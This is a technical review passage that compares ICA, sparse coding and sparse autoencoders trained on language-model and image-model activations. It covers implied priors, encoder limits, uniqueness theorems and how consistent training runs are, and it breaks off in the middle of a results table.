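Livezey and colleagues then tested the methods on noiseless 32-dimensional data generated from known, low-coherence dictionaries. For each data point, they activated k randomly chosen sources and drew their values from a Laplace distribution. They used about 20,000 data points for dictionaries with 64 atoms. They ran every method from 10 random starts and over a range of sparsity weights, then matched the learned filters to the true atoms. The error was the median angle between matched pairs, rescaled so that 0 meant perfect recovery and 1 meant no better than chance.

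With 64 atoms and 12 active sources, every method recovered the dictionary well at some sparsity weight. Score matching and the L2 cost did slightly worse than the others. Sparse coding had the disadvantage that its results got worse abruptly outside the right range of weights, while ICA's declined more gradually.

With 12 active sources, sparse coding kept recovering the dictionary as the number of atoms grew, but the ICA methods eventually failed, with score matching and the L2 cost failing first. With 64 atoms, ICA also got worse as the number of active sources fell, while sparse coding did well at every level. ICA was clearly behind with 6 active sources, and also with 96 atoms. The choice among the better penalties made little difference, so preventing duplicate filters extends the range of linear ICA only modestly.

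Suppose the data are white, the m atoms have unit length and the sources have equal variance v. Every unit-length filter then has an output variance of vm/n, and a single source can contribute at most v of it. No linear filter can therefore get more than a fraction n/m of its output variance from one source, and this limit falls as the dictionary grows. With twice as many atoms as dimensions, it is half. Even a filter that points exactly along an atom therefore gives a poor estimate of that atom's source. The recovery test doesn't measure this because it compares only directions.

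The failure on very sparse codes is more surprising. Livezey and colleagues call it counterintuitive because sparser codes make inference easier for nonlinear methods. The difference between analysis and synthesis may explain it. In the example of three atoms in the plane, if exactly one source is active at a time and the filters lie along the atoms, the mean absolute output is 0.67 times the mean absolute value of the active source. Rotating all three filters by 30 degrees lowers this to 0.58, because each filter is then perpendicular to one atom and its output is zero a third of the time. The L1 penalty is therefore lower for the wrong directions, and no penalty on the angles between filters can correct this, since the rotation leaves those angles unchanged. In sparse coding, the L1 penalty is lower for the correct directions, because rotating the atoms in the same way would raise the L1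 norm of the codes by 15%.

If all three sources are always active with Laplace-distributed values, the rotated filters lower the penalty by only 0.5%, compared with 13% before. In 32 dimensions, a dozen active sources also make the interference in each output closer to Gaussian. This should favour filters along the atoms, because the outputs of those filters contain the largest contribution from a single super-Gaussian source.

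Livezey and colleagues also tested data suited to linear filters. They drew Gaussian vectors and removed the components along a random subset of the true filters, so that the outputs of those filters were exactly zero. The methods gave more similar results than on the dictionary data. The L2 cost was again no better than the other penalties and often worse, while score matching was sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

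### Hidden duplicates in image filters

Natural images have no known dictionary, so Livezey and colleagues looked for duplicate filters instead. They trained 128 filters on whitened 8 × 8 pixel patches from van Hateren and van der Schaaf's photographs, and adjusted the sparsity weight so that the outputs were about equally sparse under every cost. With the L2 cost, on average about 8 of the 8,128 pairs of filters were nearly identical. The L4 cost gave the lowest coherence and prevented duplicates.

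The filters looked much alike under every penalty. They were edge patterns that covered similar ranges of position, orientation and scale, as in earlier ICA experiments. Livezey and colleagues warn that detecting such redundancy requires measuring the angles between filters, because neither their appearance nor their coverage reveals it.

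## Which parts of the ICA likelihood does a sparse autoencoder keep?

The training loss of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) contains the noise model and the sparse, independent prior of a noisy ICA model. Like sparse coding with MAP estimates, it omits the integral over the sources. An SAE also computes its latents in one pass through a single layer instead of searching for the MAP estimate. If the atoms are orthonormal and there are as many of them as data dimensions, these shortcuts still lead to a form of ICA. In a typical SAE, which has many overlapping atoms, both shortcuts change the result.

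### The loss as a joint density

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the activations of a one-layer language model. Their SAE computes its latents s and its reconstruction x̂ as

s = ReLU(Wₑ(x − d) + c)

x̂ = As + d

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, Wₑ contains the encoder weights, c and d are learned offsets, and every atom in A has unit length. Training minimises the average over the data of

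‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ sᵢ

The L1 penalty needs no absolute values because the latents are never negative.

Now take the model x = As + ε, with x measured from the offset d. Let the noise be Gaussian with variance σ² in every coordinate, and give each source the exponential density p(s) = (1/b)exp(−s/b) for s ≥ 0, which is one side of a Laplace density and has mean b. Then

−2σ² log p(x, s|A) = ‖x − As‖² + (2σ²/b) Σᵢ sᵢ + constant

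The squared error comes from the Gaussian noise and the L1 penalty from the exponential prior. The two expressions match if λ = 2σ²/b. Hoyer had already noted that exponential sources give the L1 penalty in non-negative sparse coding.

The penalty weight λ determines only the ratio of the noise variance to the prior scale. A noise variance of 0.1 with a prior scale of 1 gives λ = 0.2, and so does a noise variance of 0.2 with a scale of 2. Published values of λ also depend on whether the squared error is summed or averaged. Bricken and colleagues average it over the n entries of the vector but sum the penalty over the latents, so their coefficient corresponds to 2σ²/(nb). Their vectors have 512 entries, so one has to multiply their coefficient by 512 before using the formula above.

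The SAE's prior is a product over latents and over data points, as in basic ICA. *Priors in Time* (2025) derives the product over data points for four common kinds of SAE, whose sparsity constraints are sums over tokens. This prior treats tokens as independent, so it describes text poorly, because neighbouring tokens are related.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) replaces this assumption in SAEs for image models. It splits the latents of each image patch into a smooth part, which tends to agree with neighbouring patches, and a local part, which tends to differ from them. On synthetic data with known dictionaries, this method recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 settings. On activations of the image model DINOv2, the latents matched whole objects and regions better, but the reconstructions lost some fine detail.

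### What unit-length atoms put in place of the volume term

Like MAP learning in sparse coding, SAE training leaves out the width of the posterior. If two atoms with cosine μ are both active and the noise is low, the width contributes −½ log(1 − μ²) to the log-likelihood. This is 0.14 nats at μ = 0.5 and 0.83 at μ = 0.9. Without this term, the loss is biased towards atoms further apart than the true ones, as in sparse coding with unit-length atoms.

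The unit-length constraint replaces only the part of the volume term that controls scale. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists weight decay, which penalizes the squared size of the decoder weights, as another way to stop atoms from growing without limit.

Each remedy implies a different penalty for using an atom. Let S be the average value of a latent when its atom has unit length. If the atom has length ℓ, the latent averages S/ℓ. Weight decay with coefficient κ makes the total penalty λS/ℓ + κℓ², and complete ICA with an exponential prior makes it S/(bℓ) + log ℓ. Minimizing each over ℓ gives the following penalties.

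| How the method fixes the scale | Cost of an atom, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Unit-length atoms | λS |
| Weight decay | 3κ^(1/3)(λS/2)^(2/3) |
| Complete ICA | log S |

In ICA, halving the average magnitude of any latent lowers the loss by log 2. In a sparse autoencoder with unit-length atoms, halving an average of 10 lowers the loss ten times as much as halving an average of 1, so training favors sparsity in strong latents over weak ones. The difference matters less on whitened data, where independent sources have equal variance.

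The two objectives also treat unused atoms differently. A latent that never activates adds nothing to the SAE loss, but under the exponential prior it should average b, so the data should vary along its atom. If they don't, maximum likelihood would shrink the atom, which the unit-length constraint prevents. Bricken and colleagues had to handle such "dead" latents separately, by resetting them several times during training to directions the SAE reconstructed badly.

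### Exact encoding with orthonormal atoms

Suppose the dictionary is square and its atoms are orthonormal. Write uᵢ = aᵢ·x for the inner product of atom i with the data. The loss then splits into one problem per latent:

‖x − As‖² + λ Σᵢ sᵢ = Σᵢ [(uᵢ − sᵢ)² + λsᵢ]

Setting the derivative to zero gives sᵢ = uᵢ − λ/2. If this is negative, the best allowed value is zero. Therefore

s = ReLU(Aᵀx − λ/2)

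This is an SAE encoder whose weights are the transposed dictionary and whose biases are all −λ/2, and it computes the exact MAP code. For example, with λ = 0.2, it maps inner products of 1, 0.05 and −0.7 to latents of 0.9, 0 and 0.

Researchers often regard the subtraction of λ/2 as a defect. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) notes that the L1 penalty suppresses activations and harms reconstruction. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a remedy, the Gated SAE, in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*. It computes which latents are active separately from how strong they are, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first computation.

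But if the exponential prior and the noise level are right, the subtraction is correct. When the inner product u is large, the posterior for the source is close to a Gaussian centred on u − σ²/b, which equals u − λ/2. Shrinkage becomes an error when researchers choose λ to get a certain number of active latents, because the implied noise level may then be far from the real one.

### Why one layer can't explain away

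In the three-atom example from the section on overcomplete likelihoods, the second atom is the sum of the other two. If the data vector is that atom, its inner products with the three atoms are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. With λ = 0.2, the MAP code is (0, 0.9, 0), but the encoder that was exact for orthonormal atoms gives (0.4, 0.9, 0.4). The encoder's code produces a reconstruction 1.3 times as long as the data vector and has a loss of 0.43, compared with 0.19 for the MAP code.

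A higher threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the interference from an overlapping atom grows with the signal while the threshold stays fixed. Doubling the weights and setting the biases to −1 gives (0, 1, 0) for this data vector, but the same encoder gives (0, 0, 0) when the vector is halved and (1, 3, 1) when it is doubled.

Other encoder weights can help with some latents. Suppose only one source is active at a time, with a positive value. Turning the first filter 30 degrees away from its atom makes it perpendicular to the second atom and gives it a negative inner product with the third. After rescaling, latent 1 is correct for every such input. The mirror image of this filter works for latent 3.

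No filter works for latent 2. To output the right value at different signal strengths, latent 2 needs zero bias and a filter whose inner product with atom a₂ is 1. Since a₂ = a₁ + a₃, the filter's inner products with atoms a₁ and a₃ must add up to 1. At least one of them is 0.5 or more, so latent 2 also activates when only that atom is present.

Trained SAEs show the same kind of tilt. Bricken and colleagues found that when latents had similar atoms, their encoder weights pointed further apart than the atoms did, which reduced interference between the latents. In a replication published with their paper, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder weights and its atom.

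*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) explains the one-layer encoder as the first step of an iterative algorithm for sparse coding. Each step, called a proximal gradient step, adjusts the code to reduce the reconstruction error and then applies a threshold. The first step starts from a code of zero, so it thresholds the inner products Aᵀx. Later steps use the inner products of the atoms with the part of x that the current code doesn't reconstruct. In the three-atom example, the second step changes (0.4, 0.9, 0.4) to (0.15, 0.5, 0.15), and the tenth gives (0, 0.9, 0). An SAE stops after one step, and its trainable encoder weights make up for only part of the difference.

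### How much does one-step encoding cost?

Amortised inference uses one trained function for every data point instead of solving a new optimisation problem each time. The amortisation gap is the difference between the codes that the function produces and the best possible ones. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a one-layer encoder has such a gap whenever there are more sources than dimensions and two or more sources can be active together, even if a better algorithm could recover every source exactly.

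The proof uses the encoder's values before the ReLU. When only source i is active, all other latents must have values of zero or below. When sources i and j are active together, the values from the two separate inputs add up, so latent i is correct only if source j alone gives it exactly zero. Since this holds for all pairs, the m sources must produce m linearly independent patterns, which is impossible because the input has only n < m dimensions.

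The theorem concerns exact recovery of every allowed combination of sources. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out an encoder that is nearly right on most inputs. They therefore measured the gap on synthetic data, using the average correlation between true and estimated sources. The data had 16 sources in 8 dimensions, with 3 sources active at a time.

When encoders were trained directly on the true sources, a network with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 sources in 200 dimensions. When the methods learned both the dictionary and the sources, sparse coding recovered the sources more than 10% better than the other methods, and its dictionary was about 10% better than the SAE's.

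Part of sparse coding's advantage may come from the autoencoder's ReLU, which limits each latent to one sign, rather than from amortisation. The active sources had Gaussian values of either sign. A latent that matched a source perfectly when the source was positive and was zero otherwise would have a correlation of only 0.73 with it.

O'Neill and colleagues also trained three encoders on layer 9 activations from the language model GPT-2 Small, collected over 406 million tokens. Each encoder mapped the 768-dimensional activations to 16,896 latents. They then had GPT-4o write explanations for 500 random latents from each encoder and measured how well the explanations predicted when the latents were active, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

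| Encoder | Normalised squared error | Active latents per token | Dead latents | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer (SAE) | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| With a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding, 100 steps | 0.070 | about 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The encoder with a hidden layer had a lower error than the SAE and used fewer active latents, so the SAE's codes weren't the best available. The sparse-coding result is harder to interpret, because sparse coding used about half as many latents but had a somewhat higher error, and O'Neill and colleagues hadn't optimised it for data on this scale.

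Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the iterative structure and trained an encoder with five steps. On synthetic data with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the extra steps reduced the mean squared error from 0.318 to 0.001 for random atoms and from 0.319 to 0.040 for clustered atoms. On real activations, the error fell less, from 0.179 to 0.148 on the language model Pythia-160M and from 0.237 to 0.191 on DINOv2, and training runs agreed less with each other.

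Whether the gap is a problem depends on the purpose. Bricken and colleagues chose a weak encoder partly because they worried that stronger methods might find features that the language model can't access. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), however, calls closing the gap crucial for further progress in decoding neural representations. If the purpose is to estimate sources, the gap is an error. Complete, noiseless ICA has no gap, because its sources are exactly Wx.

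### The priors behind the activation functions

Many newer SAEs replace ReLU with another activation function. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. TopK keeps the k largest values, and AbsTopK, which Zhu and colleagues introduced, keeps the k largest in absolute value. Zhu and colleagues show that each function solves the one-latent-at-a-time problem above for a particular penalty. The last column of the table shows the functions' outputs for the inner products (3, 0.8, 0.2, −2), with λ = 1 and k = 2.

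| Activation | Penalty | Implied prior | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with bias −λ/2 | λ times the sum of the latents | exponential | (2.5, 0.3, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU with threshold √λ | λ for each active latent | often zero; all positive values equally likely | (3, 0, 0, 0) |
| TopK | none up to k active latents, infinite beyond | at most k active; all positive values equally likely | (3, 0.8, 0, 0) |
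| AbsTopK | as for TopK | as for TopK, but with either sign | (3, 0, 0, −2) |

The thresholds follow from the squared error. Setting a latent to zero instead of u adds u² to the error, while keeping it active adds a penalty of λ, so keeping it active lowers the total loss only if u is above √λ. Zhu and colleagues use half the squared error, which changes the thresholds to λ and √(2λ).

The exponential prior poorly describes the latents of a typical SAE. It gives a latent a 99% chance of exceeding one hundredth of its mean, whereas the average latent in the GPT-2 SAE above was active on only 0.2% of tokens. Under this prior, the zeros in an SAE's codes come only from the MAP estimate. JumpReLU and TopK imply priors that make zeros common and don't shrink the active latents.

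These priors aren't true probability densities, because no density can be uniform over all positive numbers. One could fix this by setting a maximum value, but the losses of JumpReLU and TopK SAEs don't include one. These losses therefore penalise the number of active latents but don't specify how their values are distributed, while an ICA prior specifies the whole density.

TopK also makes the latents dependent, because once k of them are active, all the others must be zero. In practice the effect is small. If exactly 32 of 16,384 latents are active, chosen at random, the pattern of active latents has an entropy of about 330 bits, while the dependence between latents, measured by multi-information, is only 3.8 bits.

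Because TopK keeps only k atoms, it also has a limited form of explaining away. With k = 1, it correctly picks the second atom in the three-atom example. But it ranks the inner products without subtracting what other atoms already explain. If the data vector is a₁ + a₂ and k = 2, TopK selects the right atoms but gives each a value of 1.5 instead of 1, because each inner product includes part of the other atom.

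### One signed source, two latents

An ICA source can be positive or negative, but a ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK latent can't be negative. So an SAE needs two latents to represent a signed source along an atom a, one with atom a and one with atom −a. Zhu and colleagues argue that this splits concepts with two opposite sides, such as male and female, between separate latents. They show an AbsTopK latent that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

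The split doesn't change the model of the data. If s⁺ and s⁻ are independent exponential variables with mean b, their difference s⁺ − s⁻ has a Laplace density with scale b. Two one-sided latents with opposite atoms therefore give the data the same likelihood as one Laplace source. The L1 losses agree too, because the smallest L1 penalty for a difference of v is |v|, reached when one latent is |v| and the other is zero.

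The split makes the latents dependent even if the underlying sources are independent, because at most one latent in each pair is active at a time. If exactly one is always active and each is equally likely to be, their mutual information is 1 bit. Anyone testing whether SAE latents are independent would first have to merge these pairs.

The evidence on signed latents is mixed. Zhu and colleagues compared activation functions on four language models and found that AbsTopK gave lower reconstruction errors than TopK and JumpReLU at most sparsity levels. Nelson and colleagues found the same on synthetic data with random atoms, where AbsTopK reduced the error from 0.447 to 0.318. But they generated these data from 4,096 signed sources. Representing those sources with one-sided latents would need 8,192 of them, and both SAEs had only 4,096.

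In their experiments on real activations, AbsTopK had slightly higher errors than TopK, with 0.177 versus 0.166 on Pythia-160M and 0.235 versus 0.217 on DINOv2. They suggest that differences in training explain the disagreement with Zhu and colleagues. Another possibility is that many features in these models are either present or absent and have no opposite, so signed latents would help little.

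### Variational SAEs

A variational autoencoder (VAE) combines the variational learning described earlier with an amortised encoder, which outputs a mean and a variance for every latent. Training maximises the same lower bound on the likelihood, and the bound's entropy term restores part of the missing volume term.

The VAEs that Lu and colleagues study have a standard Gaussian prior on each latent, not a sparse one. Their sparsity comes from the variances. A latent that the decoder uses gets a variance close to zero, while an unused latent keeps a variance of about 1 and carries only noise. To keep this noise out of its output, the decoder tends to give the latent zero weight for every input. An ordinary VAE therefore uses the same latents for all data points, unlike an SAE.

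In VAEase, Lu and colleagues multiply each latent by 1 minus its standard deviation before decoding. This removes the noise of unneeded latents and leaves the others almost unchanged, so different inputs can use different latents. Lu and colleagues prove that if the data lie on several low-dimensional surfaces, then as the decoder noise approaches zero, the best solution uses as many latents on each surface as that surface has dimensions.

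They tested this on 500,000 points from three 4-dimensional subspaces of a 40-dimensional space, where the correct number of active latents is 4 for each subspace. They also used about 2.1 million 512-dimensional activation vectors from a Pythia language model.

| Method | Active latents in the three subspaces | Reconstruction error, Pythia | Average active latents, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, L1 penalty | 10, 11, 8 | 46.2 | 38.2 |
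| SAE, logarithmic penalty | 8, 8, 8 | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| SAE, TopK | 10, 10, 7 | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| VAE | 13, 13, 13 | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 39.5 | 22.5 |

The TopK SAE allowed only 4 active latents per data point, but it used different ones for different points in the same subspace. On the Pythia activations, VAEase had the lowest error and the fewest active latents. Lu and colleagues didn't examine whether VAEase's latents were interpretable.

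They also argue that VAEase is easier to optimise. With a fixed orthonormal dictionary in d dimensions and trainable atom lengths, they prove that the VAEase loss for a single data point has one minimum, while the SAE loss can have 2^d. But the extra minima come from the weight decay in their SAE loss. Weight decay turns an L1 penalty on a latent into a penalty proportional to its 2/3 power, as in the table above, and this can give each latent one minimum at zero and another away from it. With unit-length atoms and a plain L1 penalty, the problem has a single minimum.

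VAEase isn't an ICA estimator either. Its decoder uses variances that the encoder computed from x, so the objective is no longer a lower bound on the likelihood of a model of x. The theorem also covers only the number of active latents. Four latents that span the right subspace needn't correspond to four independent sources, and a Gaussian prior has no preferred axes within that subspace.

*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests a simpler combination on a one-layer language model, adding noise to the latents of a TopK SAE before selecting the largest. When the noise variance is fixed, the entropy term is constant, and the rest of the variational penalty is the sum of squares of the values before selection. This version therefore doesn't restore the volume term, and its sparsity comes entirely from TopK. To get closer to the ICA likelihood, a variational SAE would need both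 a sparse prior and variances that depend on the input.

### The SAE closest to complete ICA

An SAE comes closest to complete ICA when it is trained on whitened activations with as many orthonormal atoms as dimensions, signed latents and an L1 penalty. Its encoder applies the transposed dictionary and then a two-sided soft threshold at λ/2. This gives the exact MAP code, so there is no amortisation gap, and the loss is the same as for ICA with a Huber prior, as in orthogonal dictionary learning. As λ approaches zero, the prior approaches the Laplace density and the latents become the linear outputs of ICA.

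A standard ReLU SAE can do the same with twice as many latents, if its atoms come in opposite pairs. For a pair with atoms a and −a, the latents ReLU(a·x − λ/2) and ReLU(−a·x − λ/2) are the positive and negative parts of the two-sided threshold. This SAE is complete ICA written in a different notation, although the opposite pairs make it look overcomplete and give it a coherence of 1.

SAEs for language models are usually much larger. The GPT-2 SAE above had 22 latents per dimension, while opposite pairs would use only two. Bricken and colleagues' SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents for 512 dimensions. Even the smallest differs from complete ICA, because its latents are one-sided and its training doesn't make the atoms orthogonal.

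## Do ICA's uniqueness guarantees cover sparse autoencoders?

ICA's uniqueness theorems don't cover SAEs as researchers train them on language models, because the theorems require independent sources and the features of language-model activations are often correlated. Theorems from dictionary learning assume sparsity instead of independence, which is closer to what an SAE assumes. But both kinds of theorem concern whether the data determine a unique dictionary. They don't guarantee that a training run will find it, and SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different dictionaries.

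### Uniqueness from independence

In 1994, Pierre Comon proved that a square, invertible A is identifiable if the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian. The distribution of the data then determines A up to the order, sign and scale of its atoms. His proof uses the older Darmois–Skitovich theorem. By that theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. Suppose a second dictionary also explains the data with independent sources. Each new source is a weighted sum of the old ones, so each non-Gaussian old source can appear in only one new source. The new sources must therefore be the old ones, reordered and rescaled.

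In 2004, Eriksson and Koivunen set out conditions that also cover overcomplete dictionaries. The dictionary is identifiable if no source is Gaussian and no two atoms are parallel. The reason lies in the characteristic function φ(t) = E[exp(i t·x)], which determines a distribution completely. For independent sources, and for t near zero,

log φ(t) = Σᵢ log φᵢ(aᵢ·t)

where φᵢ is the characteristic function of source i. Each term varies only along the direction of its atom. If a different dictionary gave the same sum, the term of any atom missing from it would have to be a polynomial, which is possible only for a Gaussian source. Independent Gaussian noise adds just a quadratic polynomial to the sum, so it doesn't hide the atoms.

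This result identifies the dictionary but not the sources, which remain uncertain even to someone who knows the atoms exactly. A similar theorem could therefore guarantee an SAE's dictionary without guaranteeing its latents for any particular token.

### Uniqueness from sparsity

Hillar and Sommer's 2015 theorem assumes that the data are noiseless and that each data vector has at most k active atoms. It also requires any 2k atoms to be linearly independent, so that different codes with at most k active coefficients never produce the same data vector. Finally, the data must include enough vectors, with varied coefficients, for every possible set of active atoms. Under these conditions, any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data with at most k active atoms per vector matches the true dictionary and codes, up to order and scale.

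A geometric example shows why independence isn't needed. If the data has four dimensions and two atoms are active at a time, the points that use atoms 1 and 2 fill a plane, and the points that use atoms 1 and 3 fill another. The two planes meet only along the line through atom 1, so their intersection identifies that atom. This works even if atoms 1 and 2 are active together more often than chance predicts, as long as each also occurs in other combinations.

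Spielman, Wang and Wright proved a uniqueness theorem for square dictionaries in 2012. They drew the coefficients independently, but mainly to ensure that the supports vary enough. Their efficient algorithm needs much sparser data than the theorem does, with at most about √n active coefficients per point, so the dictionary may be hard to find even when it is unique.

| | ICA, square dictionary | ICA, overcomplete dictionary | Sparse dictionary learning |
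|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | independent, at most one Gaussian | independent, none Gaussian | at most k active, in varied combinations |
| Atoms | linearly independent | no two parallel | any 2k linearly independent |
| Noise | none | independent Gaussian noise allowed | none in the basic theorem |
| What the data determine | atoms and sources | atoms | atoms and sources |

### Which conditions could an SAE meet?

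Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms and 40 active latents on 768-dimensional activations from Pythia-160M. This setting easily meets some of the conditions. A source that is usually exactly zero isn't Gaussian, and with almost any choice of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, every set of 80 atoms is linearly independent. Dictionaries with one-sided latents can be an exception, because they often contain nearly opposite atoms.

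Other conditions can't be met. There are about 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 atoms out of 4,096, so no data set covers every support. The activations aren't exactly sparse either. Nelson and colleagues scaled the inputs to unit length, and their TopK SAE's reconstructions missed about 17% of the squared length. The theorem also applies only to dictionaries of the true size, but researchers choose an SAE's width without knowing how many features the model has, or whether that number is well defined.

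With reconstruction errors, linear independence isn't enough, because nearly dependent atoms allow very different codes for almost the same vector. Classical guarantees therefore limit the coherence of the dictionary. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, restate one such result: a code with k active coefficients is unique if the coherence μ satisfies

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

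For k = 40, the coherence μ must be below 0.013. The Welch bound, a lower limit on coherence, is 0.033 for 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, so no dictionary of this size can meet the condition. A dictionary's codes may still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

### From a unique model to a reliable estimator

Even if only one dictionary could have generated the data, an SAE might not find it. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, separate the requirements in a theorem about two training runs, one on all the data and one on a random fraction. As the data grow, the two runs learn the same encoder and decoder directions under four conditions:

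- Both runs minimise the same loss in the limit of infinite data.
- The average loss on each sample approaches that limit.
- Training approaches the lowest possible loss.
- All minimisers of the infinite-data loss have the same directions, up to order.

ICA's theorems don't guarantee the last condition, because they aren't about the minimisers of an SAE's loss. As shown earlier, when the sources are Laplace and the atoms overlap, ICA identifies the true dictionary, but the loss for sparse coding with unit-length atoms is minimised at a different one. An SAE could therefore learn the same dictionary in every run and still be biased.

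Rotation methods in statistics are a close parallel. They look for a sparse matrix that links a few latent variables to many measurements. *Beyond Vintage Rotation* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that many common criteria don't have their optimum at the true matrix, so even an algorithm that starts there can end up elsewhere. The paper instead uses a loss with a kink at zero, much like the kink that can hold the L1 objective at the true dictionary. This works even when the latent variables are correlated. But the result doesn't transfer directly to SAEs, because the matrix is sparse rather than the latent variables, and there are fewer latent variables than measurements.

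A sparse autoencoder's one-layer encoder also can't compute the right code for every combination of overlapping atoms. Training therefore optimizes the dictionary for imperfect codes, and the result may differ from the dictionary that generated the data.

### How much do training runs agree?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets their initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder weights and once by atoms, each time choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

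By this measure, two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on 8 billion tokens of Pythia-160M activations, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched latents still had clear explanations, so an interpretable latent isn't necessarily reproducible.

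The overlap fell as SAEs got wider or had more active latents, and it rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU and Gated SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. This is consistent with their losses, since the TopK loss is the same for all codes with k active latents and the same reconstruction, while the L1 penalty favors the code with the smallest total activation.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the many local optima of the SAE loss. That is plausible, but disagreement alone can't distinguish poor optimisation from a loss with several equally good minima. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues whose results favour equally good minima for some latents. The study found that unstable latents contribute little to the reconstruction and lie in low-dimensional subspaces that are reproducible. Gaussian sources behave the same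 way in ICA, where the data determine the subspace but not the axes within it.

Ghosh and colleagues applied the same matching criterion to SAEs trained on different amounts of data, comparing each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives the percentage of shared latents. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the number of active latents over a whole batch instead of for each token.

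| Language model and SAE | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |

Reconstruction quality barely changed by comparison. Ghosh and colleagues measured how much of its ability to predict text Gemma keeps when an SAE's reconstructions replace its activations. For one ReLU SAE, the score was 0.993 after 5 million tokens and 0.995 after 500 million. So good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has settled on particular features.

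These percentages may overstate the agreement between independent runs. Ghosh and colleagues print three example pairs of matched latents, and in two of them both latents have the same index (2782, for example). Since the numbering is arbitrary, matching indices would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same initial weights. It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from data alone. Ghosh and colleagues describe the number of training steps as fixed, but also say that each activation was used once, which would mean fewer steps for the smaller data sets if the batch size was constant.

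### Can a stable dictionary have unstable codes?

Nelson and colleagues define identifiability for SAEs without reference to any true features. They require two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data to have nearly the same dictionary and codes, after reordering latents and flipping signs. The definition doesn't limit how large the differences can be, so their size matters. Because it only requires agreement between training runs, PCA would satisfy it whenever its variances are distinct, even if its axes mixed the sources.

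A stable dictionary doesn't ensure stable codes. In the three-atom dictionary from earlier, where a₂ = a₁ + a₃, the data vector a₁ + a₂ has three exact codes if two latents may be active: (1, 1, 0), (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, −1). A TopK loss is zero for all three, so two SAEs with identical atoms can use different latents for the same input. Requiring non-negative latents rules out only the last code.

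The dictionary in the proof is an extreme case, since all its atoms lie in a subspace of only k dimensions. So the theorem shows that this failure is possible, not that it occurs in trained SAEs.

To exclude such dictionaries, Nelson and colleagues adapt the restricted isometry property from signal processing. The original property requires that

(1 − δ)‖s‖² ≤ ‖As‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖s‖²

for every sufficiently sparse code s, with δ below 1. In words, any small set of atoms must be close to orthogonal. For two atoms with cosine μ, the smallest possible δ is |μ|. Checking all sets of 40 atoms is hopeless, so their approximate version considers only the atoms active in either of two observed data points.

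They prove that two SAEs with this property have nearly the same dictionaries and codes if the reconstruction error is small enough and the supports are varied enough. For each atom, some pair of observed supports must have only that atom in common, as in the example with two planes. The coefficients must also vary in every direction within each support, and each code must be the best least-squares fit for its active atoms. While formalising the proof in Lean, a proof checker, with help from GPT-6 Astra, they found that their original assumption about coefficient variation was too weak and replaced it.

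The theorem doesn't cover the SAEs they trained. For unit-length data and k = 40, its formula requires every reconstruction error to be shorter than about 0.007, even in the most favourable case. The squared errors on Pythia imply typical error lengths of about 0.4. The requirement is probably much stricter than necessary, because their best SAE on synthetic data gave almost the same codes in every run even though its typical error was about 0.03.

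During training, they penalise the squared cosines between atoms that are likely to be active together. Their full method combines this penalty with signed latents and the five-step encoder described earlier. In the table below, the number before the slash is the average cosine between matched atoms from different runs. The number after it is the overlap in active latents, which is 1 if two SAEs always activate the same ones.

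| Method | Synthetic, random atoms | Synthetic, clustered atoms | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 / 0.11 | 0.63 / 0.15 | 0.81 / 0.40 | 0.84 / 0.52 |
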